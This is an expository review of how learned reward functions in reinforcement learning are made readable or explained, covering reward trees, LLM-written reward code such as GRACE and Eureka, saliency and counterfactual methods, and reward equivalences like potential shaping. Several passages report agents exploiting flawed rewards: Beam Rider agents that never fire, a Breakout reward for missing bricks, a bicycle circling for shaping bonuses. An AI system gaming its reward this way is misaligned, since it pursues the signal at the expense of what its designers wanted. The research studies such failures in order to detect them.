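In CartPole, a standard exercise, an agent pushes a cart left and right to keep a pole balanced on it. Kalra and Brown used a synthetic judge that counted the steps on which the pole was within 12 degrees of upright and the cart was within 2.4 units of the centre of the track. They collected the trajectories with a random policy, which nearly always dropped the pole long before the cart could run off the track, so the preferences contained hardly any evidence about the cart's position. The learned tree had three nodes, and their heat maps showed a sensible limit on the pole's angle but no clear limit on the cart's position.

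When agents trained on this tree started from the usual position, their average true return was 191 out of 200 for the soft tree and 200 for the hard one. When they started at the edge of the track, the averages fell to about 9 and 8, while agents trained on the true reward still scored 172. Kalra and Brown call this *silent misalignment*, after bugs that cause no visible error. A neural-network reward had the same fault, but they could find it there only by training agents and moving the starting position. However, they knew about the bias in their data, which must have made it easier to spot in the tree.

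Their second test was a grid in which each square shows a handwritten digit and the digit is the reward. With the digits 0 to 3, a tree of three nodes was easy to read. The first node separated 1s and 2s from 0s and 3s, and the nodes below it separated the digits within each pair, partly by detecting the vertical stroke of a 1. An agent using this reward got 98% of the best possible return, against 99.5% with a neural network. With a fixed list of permitted rewards, the agent got only 72%, because the leaves output just 0 or 3. With all ten digits and 15 nodes, the tree got 97%, about the same as the network, but Kalra and Brown found it hard to tell what the nodes were doing.

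Results on the Atari games were more mixed. In Breakout, where the player scores by hitting bricks with a ball, the tree gave higher rewards to screens with many bricks already missing. Kalra and Brown found no sign that it responded to the ball hitting a brick. Rewarding missing bricks instead of hits hardly matters when every game starts with a full wall, but an agent that started with half the wall gone could collect good rewards without hitting anything.

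In Beam Rider, where the player shoots enemy ships, the tree gave a reward of 1 when a shot was about to hit and 0 when the screen flashed yellow because a ship had been destroyed. The screen also flashes yellow when the player loses a life, which probably explains the mistake. The trained agents moved to one side of the screen, stayed alive and never fired. Agents trained on a neural-network reward did the same, but only in the tree was any sign of the problem visible beforehand. The rule about the flash explains why the agents had little reason to destroy ships, but not why the reward for a shot about to hit didn't get them to fire.

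A soft tree's reward mixes all the leaves, so nobody can trace it to a single path. A *hard* version gives each state the reward of the leaf with the largest share, which restores a single path but changes the reward function. In the one-node example, states split 80 to 20 and 51 to 49 would then both get a reward of 1.

Hardening the tree did not hurt performance in CartPole and lowered it by a few percentage points in the digit grids, but the drop was larger in Atari. The best soft tree for Breakout scored 29 (the average of the middle half of the results) and 15 when hardened. For Beam Rider, the score fell from 95 to 64. The neural network scored 49 in Breakout and 255 in Beam Rider. Kalra and Brown suspect that a hard reward is too sparse, since it is the same across a large region and so doesn't show the agent which way to go. One could train on the soft tree and explain with the hard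 one, but the explanation would then describe a reward the agent wasn't trained on.

### Formulas

A formula can exactly express a smooth preference, such as the weighted sum behind the *Follow* task in the flight simulator. Researchers who search for formulas automatically often store them as *symbolic trees*, in which the leaves are variables and constants and the branches meet at operations such as addition. Despite their name, these trees contain no rules.

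*Learning Intrinsic Symbolic Rewards in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes an evolutionary search for such formulas. The algorithm keeps a population of small symbolic trees, changes some at random, swaps parts between others, and trains neural-network policies on the rewards the trees produce. The researchers knew of no earlier attempt to find an agent's reward this way. The formulas are *intrinsic rewards*, signals that help an agent learn. Such a formula can explain what trained the agent, but it isn't evidence of what anyone wanted, because it did not come from demonstrations or preferences.

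*A Hierarchical Bayesian Approach to Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (2022) uses expert data to set the rewards in a *reward machine*, a diagram of a task's stages with a reward attached to each move between stages. In the symbolic version, the designer supplies the stages and the conditions for moving between them but leaves the rewards as unknown symbols. Inverse reinforcement learning then estimates their values from a few expert demonstrations.

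The stages let the reward depend on what the agent did earlier. The manager wants the courier robot to turn the same way at both junctions, and a reward machine can express this with one stage for "turned left first" and another for "turned right first".

### Code inferred from demonstrations

*GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2026) does inverse reinforcement learning with a language model that writes reward functions in Python. The method starts from two sets of trajectories, one from an expert and one from an agent acting at random. The language model reads some of the expert trajectories and writes a first batch of programs, each meant to give high rewards to expert states and low rewards to the others.

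The next step scores each program $r$ by how well it separates the two sets:

$$f(r) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}\big[\log D_r(s)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{other}}\big[\log(1 - D_r(s))\big], \qquad D_r(s) = \frac{e^{r(s)}}{e^{r(s)} + \pi(a \mid s)}.$$

$\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the agent's policy takes action $a$ in state $s$, and $D_r(s)$ estimates the probability that the state came from the expert. If $\pi(a \mid s)$ is 0.5, a reward of 3 gives an estimate of 0.98 and a reward of −3 gives 0.09. A program scores well if its estimates are high on expert states and low on other states.

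The method can't use gradients to improve Python programs, so it evolves them. It picks programs to revise, favouring those with high scores, and shows the language model the code, some states that the code got wrong, and the rewards it gave them. The model then writes a corrected version. The best programs survive to the next round, for up to 100 rounds. One program for a gridworld at first gave the full reward whenever the agent stood next to its target. After many revisions, it did so only when the target was directly in front of the agent.

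The method can then train an agent on the best program and add the agent's trajectories to the negative examples, since they may contain cases that the program handles badly. If a program separates the data well but agents learn poorly from it, the method also instructs the language model to make the reward rise steadily along the expert's trajectories. The terms the model adds for this purpose are meant to help training, not to describe what the expert cared about.

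Sapora and colleagues tested the method on BabyAI, a family of gridworld tasks with instructions such as "go to the red ball". They compared it with training on the true reward and with GAIL, an established method that trains a neural network to tell expert behaviour from the agent's. These are success rates on some of the 20 levels:

| Level | True reward | GRACE, 8 demonstrations | GAIL, 2,000 demonstrations |
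|---|---|---|---|
| GoToRedBall | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.35 |
| OpenTwoDoors | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.37 |
| GoToDoor | 0.74 | 0.99 | 0.37 |
| PickupLoc | 0.21 | 0.26 | 0.00 |
| OpenMatchingDoor | 0.79 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| SortColors | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

GRACE did at least as well as GAIL on all 20 levels with a tiny fraction of the demonstrations. It sometimes beat the true reward, probably because the true reward comes only at the end of a task, while GRACE's programs also reward progress along the way. The comparison with GAIL isn't quite fair, though, because GRACE's programs read a grid of codes that identify each object and its colour, whereas the GAIL network took pictures as input.

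The language model may also have seen BabyAI's code during its training, so Sapora and colleagues invented three new levels, including the last two in the table. These don't settle the matter, because even the true reward produced hardly any successes on two of them. On the third, OpenMatchingDoor, the true reward did produce successes, but GRACE fell well short of it.

Sapora and colleagues also tested GRACE on four simulated bodies that learn to move in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. With the open model Qwen3-Coder, GRACE reached an average return of 6,085 on the Ant, close to the 6,239 from the true reward and above GAIL's 5,521 with 200 demonstrations. On the Humanoid, GRACE reached 5,921, below GAIL's 6,521. They suspect that language models struggle with the long lists of numbers that describe a humanoid body. Finding each MuJoCo reward took an average of about 2,000 language model calls.

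### A program for setting a timer

The third test used recordings of people operating Android phones. From 12 demonstrations of setting a timer, most of them used for learning and the rest for testing, GRACE produced a program of about 220 lines, most of which deal with reading the screen and the instruction. The part that sets the reward comes down to this:

```python
def reward(screen, instruction):
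    goal = digits_requested(instruction)   # "500" for five minutes
    typed = digits_shown(screen)
    if typed == goal:
        return 100.0
    r = 0.2 if timer_tab_open(screen) else 0.0
    return r + 0.7 * share_matched_from_start(typed, goal)
```

For a five-minute timer, opening the Timer tab earns a reward of 0.2. Typing the 5 raises it to 0.43, the first zero to 0.67, and the second zero to the full 100. An agent trained on this program should open the tab and type the digits in order. It has no reason to press Start, since the timer need not be running, according to a comment in the code. Entering the time may have been enough for the test that Sapora and colleagues used, which is called ClockTimerEntry, but most people who ask for a timer want it to run.

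### Code written from instructions

Other systems have a language model write reward code without showing it any behaviour. Eureka gives the model the environment's source code and a task description, then has it revise the reward using statistics from training. According to the survey *Weights or Skills?* (2026), Eureka's rewards outperformed those written by human experts on 83% of 29 simulated tasks. Text2Reward works from a task description and a compact summary of the environment, and people can then suggest corrections. Its rewards matched or beat expert-written ones on most of 17 tasks.

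Such a program shows how the language model interpreted the designer's request. If the designer types "deliver parcels quickly and stay dry", the courier's reward will contain a penalty for wet floors even if nobody in the office minds a wet robot. A program inferred from human couriers' behaviour would contain that penalty only if the couriers avoided wet floors or appeared to. It could also include a preference that nobody had thought to write down.

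In practice the difference is one of degree. GRACE's timer program takes the timer's length from the user's instruction. Sapora and colleagues point out that Eureka relies on the true reward to judge its programs, so a term may survive because it speeds up training and not because the designer cares about it. *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes ELEMENTAL as a combination of the two approaches. A model that handles both images and text writes the features, and inverse reinforcement learning builds the reward from them.

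### Readable code with the wrong variables

Zhang and colleagues object that reward code shifts much of the difficulty to choosing features and getting reliable access to the state. If the available variables leave out something important, a program can run exactly as written and still reward the wrong behaviour.

GRACE shows that access to the right variables is not enough either. On SortColors, where the agent has to put two balls in particular rooms, some programs rewarded picking up and dropping both balls without checking where they landed, even though the grid included their positions. Sapora and colleagues still report that GRACE's programs separated expert states from the others with perfect accuracy on every BabyAI level. Those other states came from an agent acting at random, which presumably almost never carried both balls anywhere, so nothing in the data penalised the omission.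 Adding one trajectory that drops the balls in the wrong place would help, but only if someone anticipates the flaw.

Better variable names would at least make omissions easier to notice. GRACE's reward for the Hopper, a one-legged robot in MuJoCo, refers to its inputs only by number. According to one comment, the program adds a bonus when variable 0 is negative, but the line below it subtracts from the reward in that case. The program as a whole rewards keeping variable 0 near zero, so a reader who trusted the comment would misunderstand what it rewards.

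Memery and Subr (2026) say in *Discovering High Level Patterns from Simulation Traces* that Eureka's rewards are hard to interpret. They instead build reward programs from a library of named events, such as a ball rolling over an obstacle. Each name stands for a small program that detects the event. The names make the reward easier to read, provided each detector finds what its name describes. The score used to search for detectors doesn't measure this directly. It is higher for detectors that give similar annotations to similar simulations and add something new to the library.

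### How the forms compare

For structured data, code is the most expressive of these forms. A program can compute features such as whether a target is two squares away or directly in front, whereas Bewley and colleagues had to give their trees 30 ready-made features. Like a reward machine, a program can also keep track of earlier events, although some GRACE programs for OpenTwoDoors ignored the order in which the doors had to open.

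Sapora and colleagues point out that a goal like "navigate to the cat" is easy to say but very hard to program from pixels. They suggest letting reward code call a trained image classifier. The logic would stay readable, but "cat" would mean whatever the classifier labels as a cat. Soft trees can learn from pixels directly, but the reader then has to interpret heat maps or rows of screenshots.

A small tree of hard rules is the easiest to check completely, because it has a finite list of leaves and each leaf covers a box with known edges. A program has no such list, and a mistake in it can be far from the lines that set the reward. But anyone can run a program on an invented case in a fraction of a second, without training an agent. The timer program searches the instruction for a number and uses 60 seconds if there is none. If the instruction asked for a timer of "half an hour", the program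 would give the full reward for a one-minute timer.

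## How can a reward computed by an opaque network be explained?

Anyone can also run a neural network on invented cases, but it is hard to know which cases to invent. A reader can get ideas for cases from the timer program's code, but not from a network's weights. Most learned reward functions are neural networks, including the reward models that developers use to train language models, so researchers have looked for ways to explain them after training.

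In 2020, Michaud and colleagues believed they were the first to apply neural network interpretability methods to reward functions. Earlier work had used such methods mainly on policies.

### From heat maps to test cases

*Gradient saliency* measures how sensitive the reward is to each part of the input. For a transition from state $s$ to state $s'$ by action $a$, it calculates

$$\frac{\partial R}{\partial (s,a,s')}.$$

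If the states are pictures, the gradient gives the rate at which the reward changes as each pixel gets slightly brighter. Michaud and colleagues drew the sizes of these rates as a heat map. The map shows which pixels the network is sensitive to but not how it uses them, and it only covers small changes. If the courier's reward dropped by 6 at the edge of a puddle and stayed level on both sides, the gradient would be zero nearly everywhere, and the map could miss the puddle.

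*Occlusion maps* show how much the predicted reward changes when each region of a picture is blurred in turn. Blurring removes information about exactly where things are. The method suits video games, where the relevant objects cover many pixels and changing a single pixel may have no effect.

*Counterfactual inputs* are transitions made by hand, including ones that cannot occur in the environment. They take longer to produce than a heat map, but they can test a specific guess. Michaud and colleagues therefore used heat maps to form guesses and counterfactual inputs to test them. They also tried several other techniques, including Shapley values, but found these worked poorly on their reward functions.

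### A reward for not seeing the goal

The first test was a gridworld, shown to the network as an 11-by-11-pixel greyscale image. The agent gets a reward of 1 when it covers a goal square and 0 otherwise. At the start of each episode, the goal appears at random in the top left or the bottom right.

Michaud and colleagues trained a network to predict this reward from a picture before a step and a picture after it. They trained it on the true reward values for transitions produced by an expert policy. This should be easier than learning from people, whose judgements are noisy and often biased.

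The environment's own code locates the goal in the earlier picture and then checks whether the agent covers it in the later one. A network that worked the same way would need both pictures. But the gradients were far larger for the later picture, so the network apparently did not use the earlier one and must have computed the reward another way.

In this world there is a simple one. When the agent reaches the goal, it covers it, and the goal disappears from view. Michaud and colleagues guessed that the network's output was 0 if a goal was visible in the later picture and 1 if not. They checked this with three invented transitions:

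| Invented transition | True reward | Network's output |
|---|---|---|
| No goal anywhere | 0 | close to 1 |
| Two goals, with the agent on one of them | 1 | close to 0 |
| Many goals, with the agent on one of them | 1 | a large negative number |

The network had indeed learned that no visible goal means a reward. But the guess needed a correction, because the last row shows that the output keeps falling below 0 as more goals come into view. Nobody could have noticed this on the original task, where the network's outputs closely matched the true reward.

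Next, Michaud and colleagues used the same network in a world that always has two goals, one in each corner, where reaching either is worth 1. The network's outputs were wrong on almost every step. They were about 0 when the agent reached a goal and slightly negative otherwise. Yet policies trained on these outputs earned almost the same true return as policies trained on the true reward.

The likely reason is that the agent still received more reward for reaching a goal than for not reaching one. An agent choosing between rewards of 0 and slightly less than 0 has the same preference as one choosing between 1 and 0, at least when it has no other options. Michaud and colleagues attributed this to luck, and they described a world that also contains an object that removes all the goals when the agent reaches it. The learned reward is close to 1 when no goal is in view, so the agent would have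 a strong incentive to go to that object, and its true return would be 0.

The saliency maps and the three test cases correctly describe what the network computes, but they would be the same whether this flaw was harmless or catastrophic. Its severity depends on what else the agent can do.

### The score in the corner of the screen

The same problem came up when Michaud and colleagues used occlusion maps on two Atari games. In Breakout, the reward network was most sensitive to the ball's position, which makes sense, but in Seaquest, a submarine game, it was most sensitive to the score display.

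The difference comes from when each game updates its displayed score. Seaquest updates it on the same step as the reward, so the network only had to detect that some pixels in the score had changed and didn't need to read the digits. Breakout updates its score one step too late for this shortcut to work.

When the researchers removed the score from the screen, the outputs of the Breakout network stayed the same and those of the Seaquest network became much noisier. One would expect agents trained on the noisy reward to do badly. These are the true returns of agents trained for 10 million steps, with the reward networks unchanged:

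| Game | Trained on the true reward | Trained on the learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout, score shown | 360 | 142 |
| Breakout, score removed | 259 | 90 |
| Seaquest, score shown | 1,746 | 712 |
| Seaquest, score removed | 934 | 540 |

Without the score, the Seaquest agent trained on the learned reward lost 24% of its return. The one trained on the true reward lost 47%, even though its reward was unchanged. The table has only one figure per condition, so chance may explain part of the difference, but the noisy reward didn't ruin the agent.

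An occlusion map can look right even when the learned reward is a poor substitute for the true one. The map for Breakout highlighted the ball, as it should, but an agent trained on that network's reward scored 142, compared with 360 for an agent trained on the true reward.

Michaud and colleagues concluded that these tools can show when a reward function's output will change, but not whether the agent's behaviour will change too. The tools treat all changes in output as equally important. Multiplying every reward by 100 changes the outputs a great deal but leaves the best policy the same. Swapping the rewards of the best and second-best states may barely change the outputs, yet send the agent to a different state. *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability* (Jenner and Gleave, 2022) addresses part of this problem by converting a reward function into a simpler, equivalent one before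 visualising it.

### Simpler models and human testers

Another approach is to fit a readable model to the network's outputs and explain that model instead. Michaud and colleagues describe an example by Russell and Santos (2019), who fitted decision trees to a given reward function. Russell and Santos then ranked the features twice, once for the whole environment and once for a single state. For the single state they used LIME, which fits a weighted sum to the outputs around one input. They argue that if the two rankings largely agree, a reader can trust them as an explanation of the reward.

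Michaud and colleagues objected that the reward function may have flaws that the simplified model doesn't capture. In their own gridworld, for example, a tree with the single rule "is the agent on the goal?" would reproduce the network's output on practically all the recorded transitions. The rankings could agree perfectly, and the reader would conclude that the network had learned exactly what it should. But the tree and the network differ only on cases that the data don't contain, such as a world with no goal, and a safety check is meant to cover those cases.

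Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein (2023), in *Explanation-Guided Reward Alignment*, use explanations to correct the reward. Suppose a self-driving car learns from recordings in which drivers always stop for a pedestrian walking dogs, and dogs never appear on their own. The recordings fit a reward for stopping for pedestrians with dogs, but they fit equally well a reward for stopping for pedestrians *or* dogs, or for any object, even a plastic bag.

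A human tester asks for an explanation of the reward in a familiar situation, such as a pedestrian crossing with dogs. The system returns the reward and a weight for each feature, computed with gradients, saliency maps or LIME. If the dogs have a low weight, the tester can see that the car might not stop for a stray dog, even though no recording shows one. The system then presents the explanation of a different reward function that also fits the recordings, and the tester picks the better explanation. The algorithm rules out reward functions whose explanations conflict with the tester's choices, and repeats the process until a reward function passes every test.

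Mahmud and colleagues report that this improved the learned rewards in five domains. It relies on a tester who knows which features should matter and always judges correctly, and on features that people can recognise. "Dog" is easy to judge. In the gridworld's heat maps, a tester would have seen bright pixels around the right objects but would still have had to work out how the network used them.

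### Comparing what happened with what could have happened

Michaud and colleagues made their counterfactual inputs by hand, which is slow and depends on someone thinking of good ones. Wehner, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert (2024), in *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories*, automated the search. Each explanation pairs two short stretches of behaviour that start in the same state, one from the agent's actual trajectory and one invented, and gives the average reward per step for each. If a car gets 4 for driving straight and would have got 2 for swerving, a reader may guess that the reward function penalises swerving or getting close to the other lane.

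The explanations use whole stretches of behaviour because altering a single state could produce a situation that no sequence of actions leads to. It could also hide plans that take several steps.

There are countless alternatives to any trajectory, so the search needs a definition of a good one. Wehner and colleagues took six criteria from research on explanation and psychology:

| Criterion | What the search favours |
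|---|---|
| Validity | a large gap between the two average rewards |
| Proximity | two stretches with similar positions, actions and surroundings |
| Diversity | lengths, starting times and directions of change unlike those of earlier explanations |
| State importance | a starting state in which the policy strongly prefers some actions to others |
| Realisticness | an alternative with a high reward, which a trained agent would be more likely to produce |
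| Sparsity | short stretches, so that there is less to compare |

The search scales each criterion to between 0 and 1 and takes a weighted sum. Validity conflicts with sparsity, and also with proximity, because two very similar stretches seldom have very different rewards.

The main search method adapts Monte Carlo tree search, a technique best known from programs that play board games. Starting from each state of the original trajectory, it tries an action, continues with random actions until the stretch ends, and scores the finished pair on the six criteria. After ten trials it commits to the action with the best scores and repeats the process from the next state. When it has built an alternative from every starting point, it keeps the pair with the highest score. A faster method departs from the original trajectory for three steps and then follows the agent's policy.

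Short excerpts can mislead, as the courier example shows. Suppose the search pairs the first three steps of the dry route with the whole three-step wet route. The dry steps average −1, while the wet route averages 0.33 because it includes the delivery. Both averages are correct, and the gap between them would raise the pair's validity score. But a hurried reader could conclude that the reward function favours wet floors, because the excerpt stops four steps before the delivery on the dry route. The stretches the tree search found averaged under three steps.

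### A test without people

Wehner and colleagues tried their method on a gridworld representing a burning building. The agent has 75 steps to rescue seven people and can also use a fire extinguisher. A neural network learned the reward from 1,000 expert demonstrations by inverse reinforcement learning. The search then produced one explanation for each of 1,000 new trajectories.

A second neural network stood in for the human reader. It received 46 hand-made features of each stretch, such as how many people the agent had saved, along with the average rewards. After training on 800 explanations, it was tested on predicting the rewards of stretches it had not seen, and the difference in reward between the two stretches of a pair. Successful predictions would mean that the explanations contained general information about the reward function.

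The correlation between the stand-in's predictions and the actual rewards reached at most 0.60, which corresponds to about 36% of the variation. The tree search produced the most informative explanations, followed by the faster method, with randomly generated alternatives far behind. Their average weighted scores across the six criteria were 1.44, 1.32 and 1.1, respectively. The better explanations took longer to find, at about 15 seconds each for the tree search, 5 seconds for the faster method and a fraction of a second for the random one.

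Wehner and colleagues give several possible reasons for the gap between 0.60 and a perfect score. The 46 features may have left out something important, or 800 examples may have been too few. The reward function was also noisy, often giving different rewards to situations that looked alike, so there may have been no simple pattern to find.

The results also changed when a linear model replaced the neural network. The correlations dropped to between 0.1 and 0.4, and the faster search did better than the tree search. Wehner and colleagues treat this as weak evidence because the linear model did badly throughout, but it leaves some doubt about which method a person would learn more from. Validity was the most useful criterion for the neural network. Short stretches hardly helped it, but people may well need them because they can only keep track of a few differences at once.

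All three methods show readers pairs, so the experiment can't establish that the comparison itself helps. Seeing 1,600 separate stretches with their rewards might have taught the stand-in just as much. The experiment also measured prediction, and a reader who can predict the reward of typical behaviour may still overlook a rare and dangerous exception. Wehner and colleagues acknowledge that they tested one reward function in one small environment, with no human readers.

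### What people have been able to use

Most tests with people have used rewards that were already simple. Sanneman and Shah (2021), in *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration*, reviewed earlier experiments and found no comprehensive way to measure whether someone understands a reward function. Some studies had only asked participants how helpful an explanation was. Sanneman and Shah limited their own work to linear rewards.

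More recent work in robotics also uses linear rewards. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), a robot arm learns from demonstrations how to carry a mug of coffee. Its reward is a weighted sum of four named features, such as the distance to a laptop. If people keep the mug upright in every demonstration but pass the laptop at varying distances, they may not care about the laptop, or they may have been too focused on the mug to attend to it. The system detects such ambiguous features by their variation across demonstrations, names the uncertain one in a sentence, and asks for more demonstrations.

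Twelve people tried this on a real robot. Each gave extra demonstrations under three conditions, and the researchers measured how much the learned reward improved, on a scale where 1 is the full range of true rewards in the test set. The reward improved by 0.021 when the system had named the feature. It got worse by 0.018 when people got no guidance and by 0.016 when they first watched the arm act on what it had learned so far, so watching was no better than no guidance. The gain from the explanation is small, and it isn't due to the sentence alone, because the algorithm also gave extra weight to the named feature in those demonstrations. The researchers had also made sure that the system always named the right feature.

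A follow-up, *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), had twelve people compare pairs of simulated trajectories instead. As before, naming the uncertain feature led to a more accurate reward. Participants also found these questions easier and less burdensome, but did not significantly prefer them. One participant was unsure how much priority to give the named feature over the others. A similar problem seemed to arise in simulations where only one feature was uncertain. Answers about that feature helped at first, but accuracy later declined because the answers contained no information about how to balance it against the rest.

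An explanation can mention the laptop because the laptop is a named input to the reward. A network that computes its reward from camera images has no named inputs, so someone would have to put its heat maps into words before asking anyone for help.

Researchers have done some tests of counterfactual explanations with people, but mostly as explanations of policies. In one system that Saulières describes, the user suggests a different action, and the program compares what follows from each action by the types of reward involved. In August 2026, *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* still described counterfactual methods in reinforcement learning as confined to simplified environments like gridworlds and Atari games. That is slightly too strict, since *Counterfactual Explanations for Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning* (2025) mentions user studies with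 videos from a highway simulator. Those videos showed what would have happened if the agent had chosen differently, but did not help anyone check a learned reward.

### Readable from the start or explained afterwards?

Wehner and colleagues explain networks after training because a readable form can make a reward function perform worse, while explaining a trained network doesn't affect its performance. The earlier experiments partly support them. Agents did somewhat worse with trees than with networks in the flight simulator and much worse in Beam Rider, but GRACE's programs at least matched a network in BabyAI, so the effect on performance depends on the task and the form.

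When a reward is written in a readable form, the text is the function that trains the agent, so a reader can misunderstand it but it can't differ from the reward. For a network, the faithfulness of an explanation depends on the method. Counterfactual inputs and trajectories show rewards that the network really gives, but the reader can generalise from them wrongly, as happened with the first guess about the gridworld network. Saliency maps show real gradients, but the reader has to guess the computation behind them. A surrogate tree is a different function from the network. Training the agent on the surrogate instead would make the explanation faithful again, at the expense of any performance lost through the simplification.

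Omissions are harder to find in a network than in a tree. Bewley and colleagues checked the 17 leaves of their Chase tree and established that no rule penalised flying too close to the target. With a network, they could have tested a hundred close approaches, found no penalty, and still not known whether another approach would be penalised. Michaud and colleagues warned that their methods could give engineers "a false sense of security", because failing to find a fault doesn't show that there is none.

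## When do different reward functions stand for the same behaviour?

Two reward functions can give different rewards at every step and still have the same best policy. Anyone who explains an agent by reading its reward function, or by testing that function on invented cases, therefore needs to know which changes to the rewards would change the agent's behaviour.

### Potential shaping

Designers often add small rewards for progress to help an agent learn faster, but these can teach it the wrong behaviour. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, describes a simulated bicycle whose designers rewarded it for moving towards a goal but did not punish it for moving away, so it learned to drive in circles. In Klassen's simplified version, every step gives a reward of −1, and a step towards the goal adds 3. One step forward and one step back then give a total reward of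 1, so the agent gets more reward by circling for ever than by reaching the goal.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, studied a kind of bonus that avoids this problem. The designer gives each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its *potential*, and changes the reward to

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

The agent gains the potential of each state it enters and loses it when it leaves. On the bicycle, a step back would subtract the 3 that the step forward had added.

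To see that this *potential shaping* leaves the best policies unchanged, add up the new rewards over an episode of $T$ steps:

$$G' = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big[r_{t+1} + \gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = G + \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0).$$

The potential of each intermediate state appears twice, with opposite signs and the same power of $\gamma$, so the two terms cancel. Only the first and last potentials remain. If the end of an episode has a potential of 0, then $G' = G - \Phi(s_0)$. If the episode never ends, discounting shrinks the last term to 0, provided the potentials are bounded. The policy doesn't affect the starting state, so every policy's expected return falls by the same amount and the ranking of policies stays the same. The same argument works from any later state $s$, where all the action values fall by $\Phi(s)$.

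Suppose the courier's junction has a potential of 4, the delivery point has a potential of 0, and there is no discounting. The two squares between them on the wet route have potentials of −3 and 3, in that order, and the six on the dry route have potentials of 6, 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1. The wet patch is still on the second step of the wet route.

| Route | Original rewards | Return | Shaped rewards | Return |
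|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wet | −1, −7, 9 | 1 | −8, −1, 6 | −3 |
| Dry | −1 six times, then 9 | 3 | 1, then −2 five times, then 8 | −1 |

Shaping changes the reward for every step and lowers both returns by 4, but the robot still takes the dry route. The reward for crossing the water is now no lower than the reward for an ordinary step was before, and the penalty has moved to the step before the crossing. Someone who read only the shaped rewards would conclude that the robot dislikes the entrance to the wet corridor but doesn't mind water.

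### Which equivalences survive a change of environment?

Potential shaping leaves the optimal policies unchanged however the environment responds to the agent's actions, as long as the discount factor stays the same. Multiplying all rewards by a positive number does too. According to *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, any other change may lead to a suboptimal policy unless we assume more about the environment.

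Scaling the rewards does affect an agent that chooses noisily. If the courier's rewards double, the difference in reward between its routes doubles too, so a noisy courier chooses the worse route less often. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on how people choose routes and activities, points out that an observer can't detect the doubling if the noise has also doubled.

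The review counts adding the same number to every reward as safe only when the length of an episode is fixed or otherwise controlled. If we subtract 1 from the reward for every step, the dry route returns −4 and the wet one −2, so the courier robot takes the wet route. If we add 2 instead, an ordinary step has a reward of 1, and the robot does best by never delivering the parcel.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) describes another change, called *S′-redistribution*, which moves reward between the possible next states of an action while keeping the average the same. Suppose the courier steps up to a door that is open half the time, and gets a reward of −1 either way. Changing the reward to 9 if the door is open and −11 if it is shut keeps the average at −1, so the best policy stays the same.

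Then a carpenter fixes the door so that it is open nine times out of ten. The original reward for stepping up to it is still −1, but the redistributed one now averages 7, so the robot could gain reward by walking up to the door again and again. Skalse and colleagues proved a general version of this. Data that can't rule out redistribution put no limit on the expected reward of any action whose consequences have changed. The result depends on letting the reward vary with the next state, because a reward that depends only on the state and action can't be redistributed.

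### What behaviour leaves open

Inverse reinforcement learning infers rewards from behaviour, so it has to deal with all these equivalences. A flawless courier's behaviour shows only that its penalty for water is at least 4, and the full set of rewards that fit is much larger than this range of penalties. Skalse and colleagues worked out exactly which rewards are consistent with an optimal policy. By their result, we can construct such a reward by assigning any number $\Psi(s)$ to each state. We give every optimal action an expected reward of $\Psi(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\Psi(s')]$, and every other action less than the same formula gives for it. The observed policy is then optimal for any choice of $\Psi$.

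If a reward function only has to make the observed behaviour optimal, a reward of 0 for everything also qualifies, because all behaviour is optimal under it. Any constant reward qualifies in the continuing environments that Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) analyse in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*. They warn that a solver may return such a reward, depending on how it breaks ties.

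If a demonstrator is noisy, its behaviour can rule out a constant reward, because under a constant reward it would choose at random. Skalse and colleagues found that, under a standard model of noisy behaviour, reward functions that produce the same behaviour can differ only by potential shaping, redistribution, and the rewards of unreachable transitions. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends results of this kind to continuous states and actions.

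What remains is still a problem for explanation. In the model set out by Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, a demonstrator picks an action with a probability proportional to $e^{Q(s,a)}$. If $V(s)$ is the logarithm of the sum of these exponentials, then $\log\pi(a\mid s) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$, and writing out $Q$ gives

$$\log \pi(a\mid s) = R(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')] - V(s).$$

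The left side is the degenerate reward that Rawat and Rust describe, which is high for whatever the agent is likely to do. The right side is the true reward after potential shaping, averaged over next states. The two rewards are therefore equivalent, and no amount of behaviour in the same building could distinguish them. They can lead to different behaviour in a new building, because averaging over next states is a kind of redistribution.

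Economists usually attribute the noise to circumstances that the observer can't see, while machine learning researchers usually assume that the agent gets a bonus for varying its behaviour. Kang proves that, with matching scales, both assumptions predict exactly the same data. An observer therefore can't tell from the data alone whether a driver had a private reason for an unusual turn.

Comparisons can narrow down the reward function much further. Skalse and colleagues show that unlimited data determine the reward of every possible transition if people compare clips of every kind, including single steps and empty clips, and the noise in their choices follows the Bradley-Terry model exactly. Perfectly consistent judges would reveal less, because their answers don't show how much better one clip is than another. If people compare only whole trajectories from an initial state, some potential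 shaping remains undetectable.

### Choosing one reward from the set

Researchers can single out one reward function by adding a convention. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) describes several, such as fixing the reward of one reference action in every state, or requiring the rewards in each state to add up to zero. If someone has measured the reference action's reward, fixing it at that value adds information. Otherwise the convention only picks one of the reward functions that fit the behaviour equally well. If an explanation contrasts a reward of 0 for waiting with a reward of 2 for walking, the analyst may have chosen the 0 by convention.

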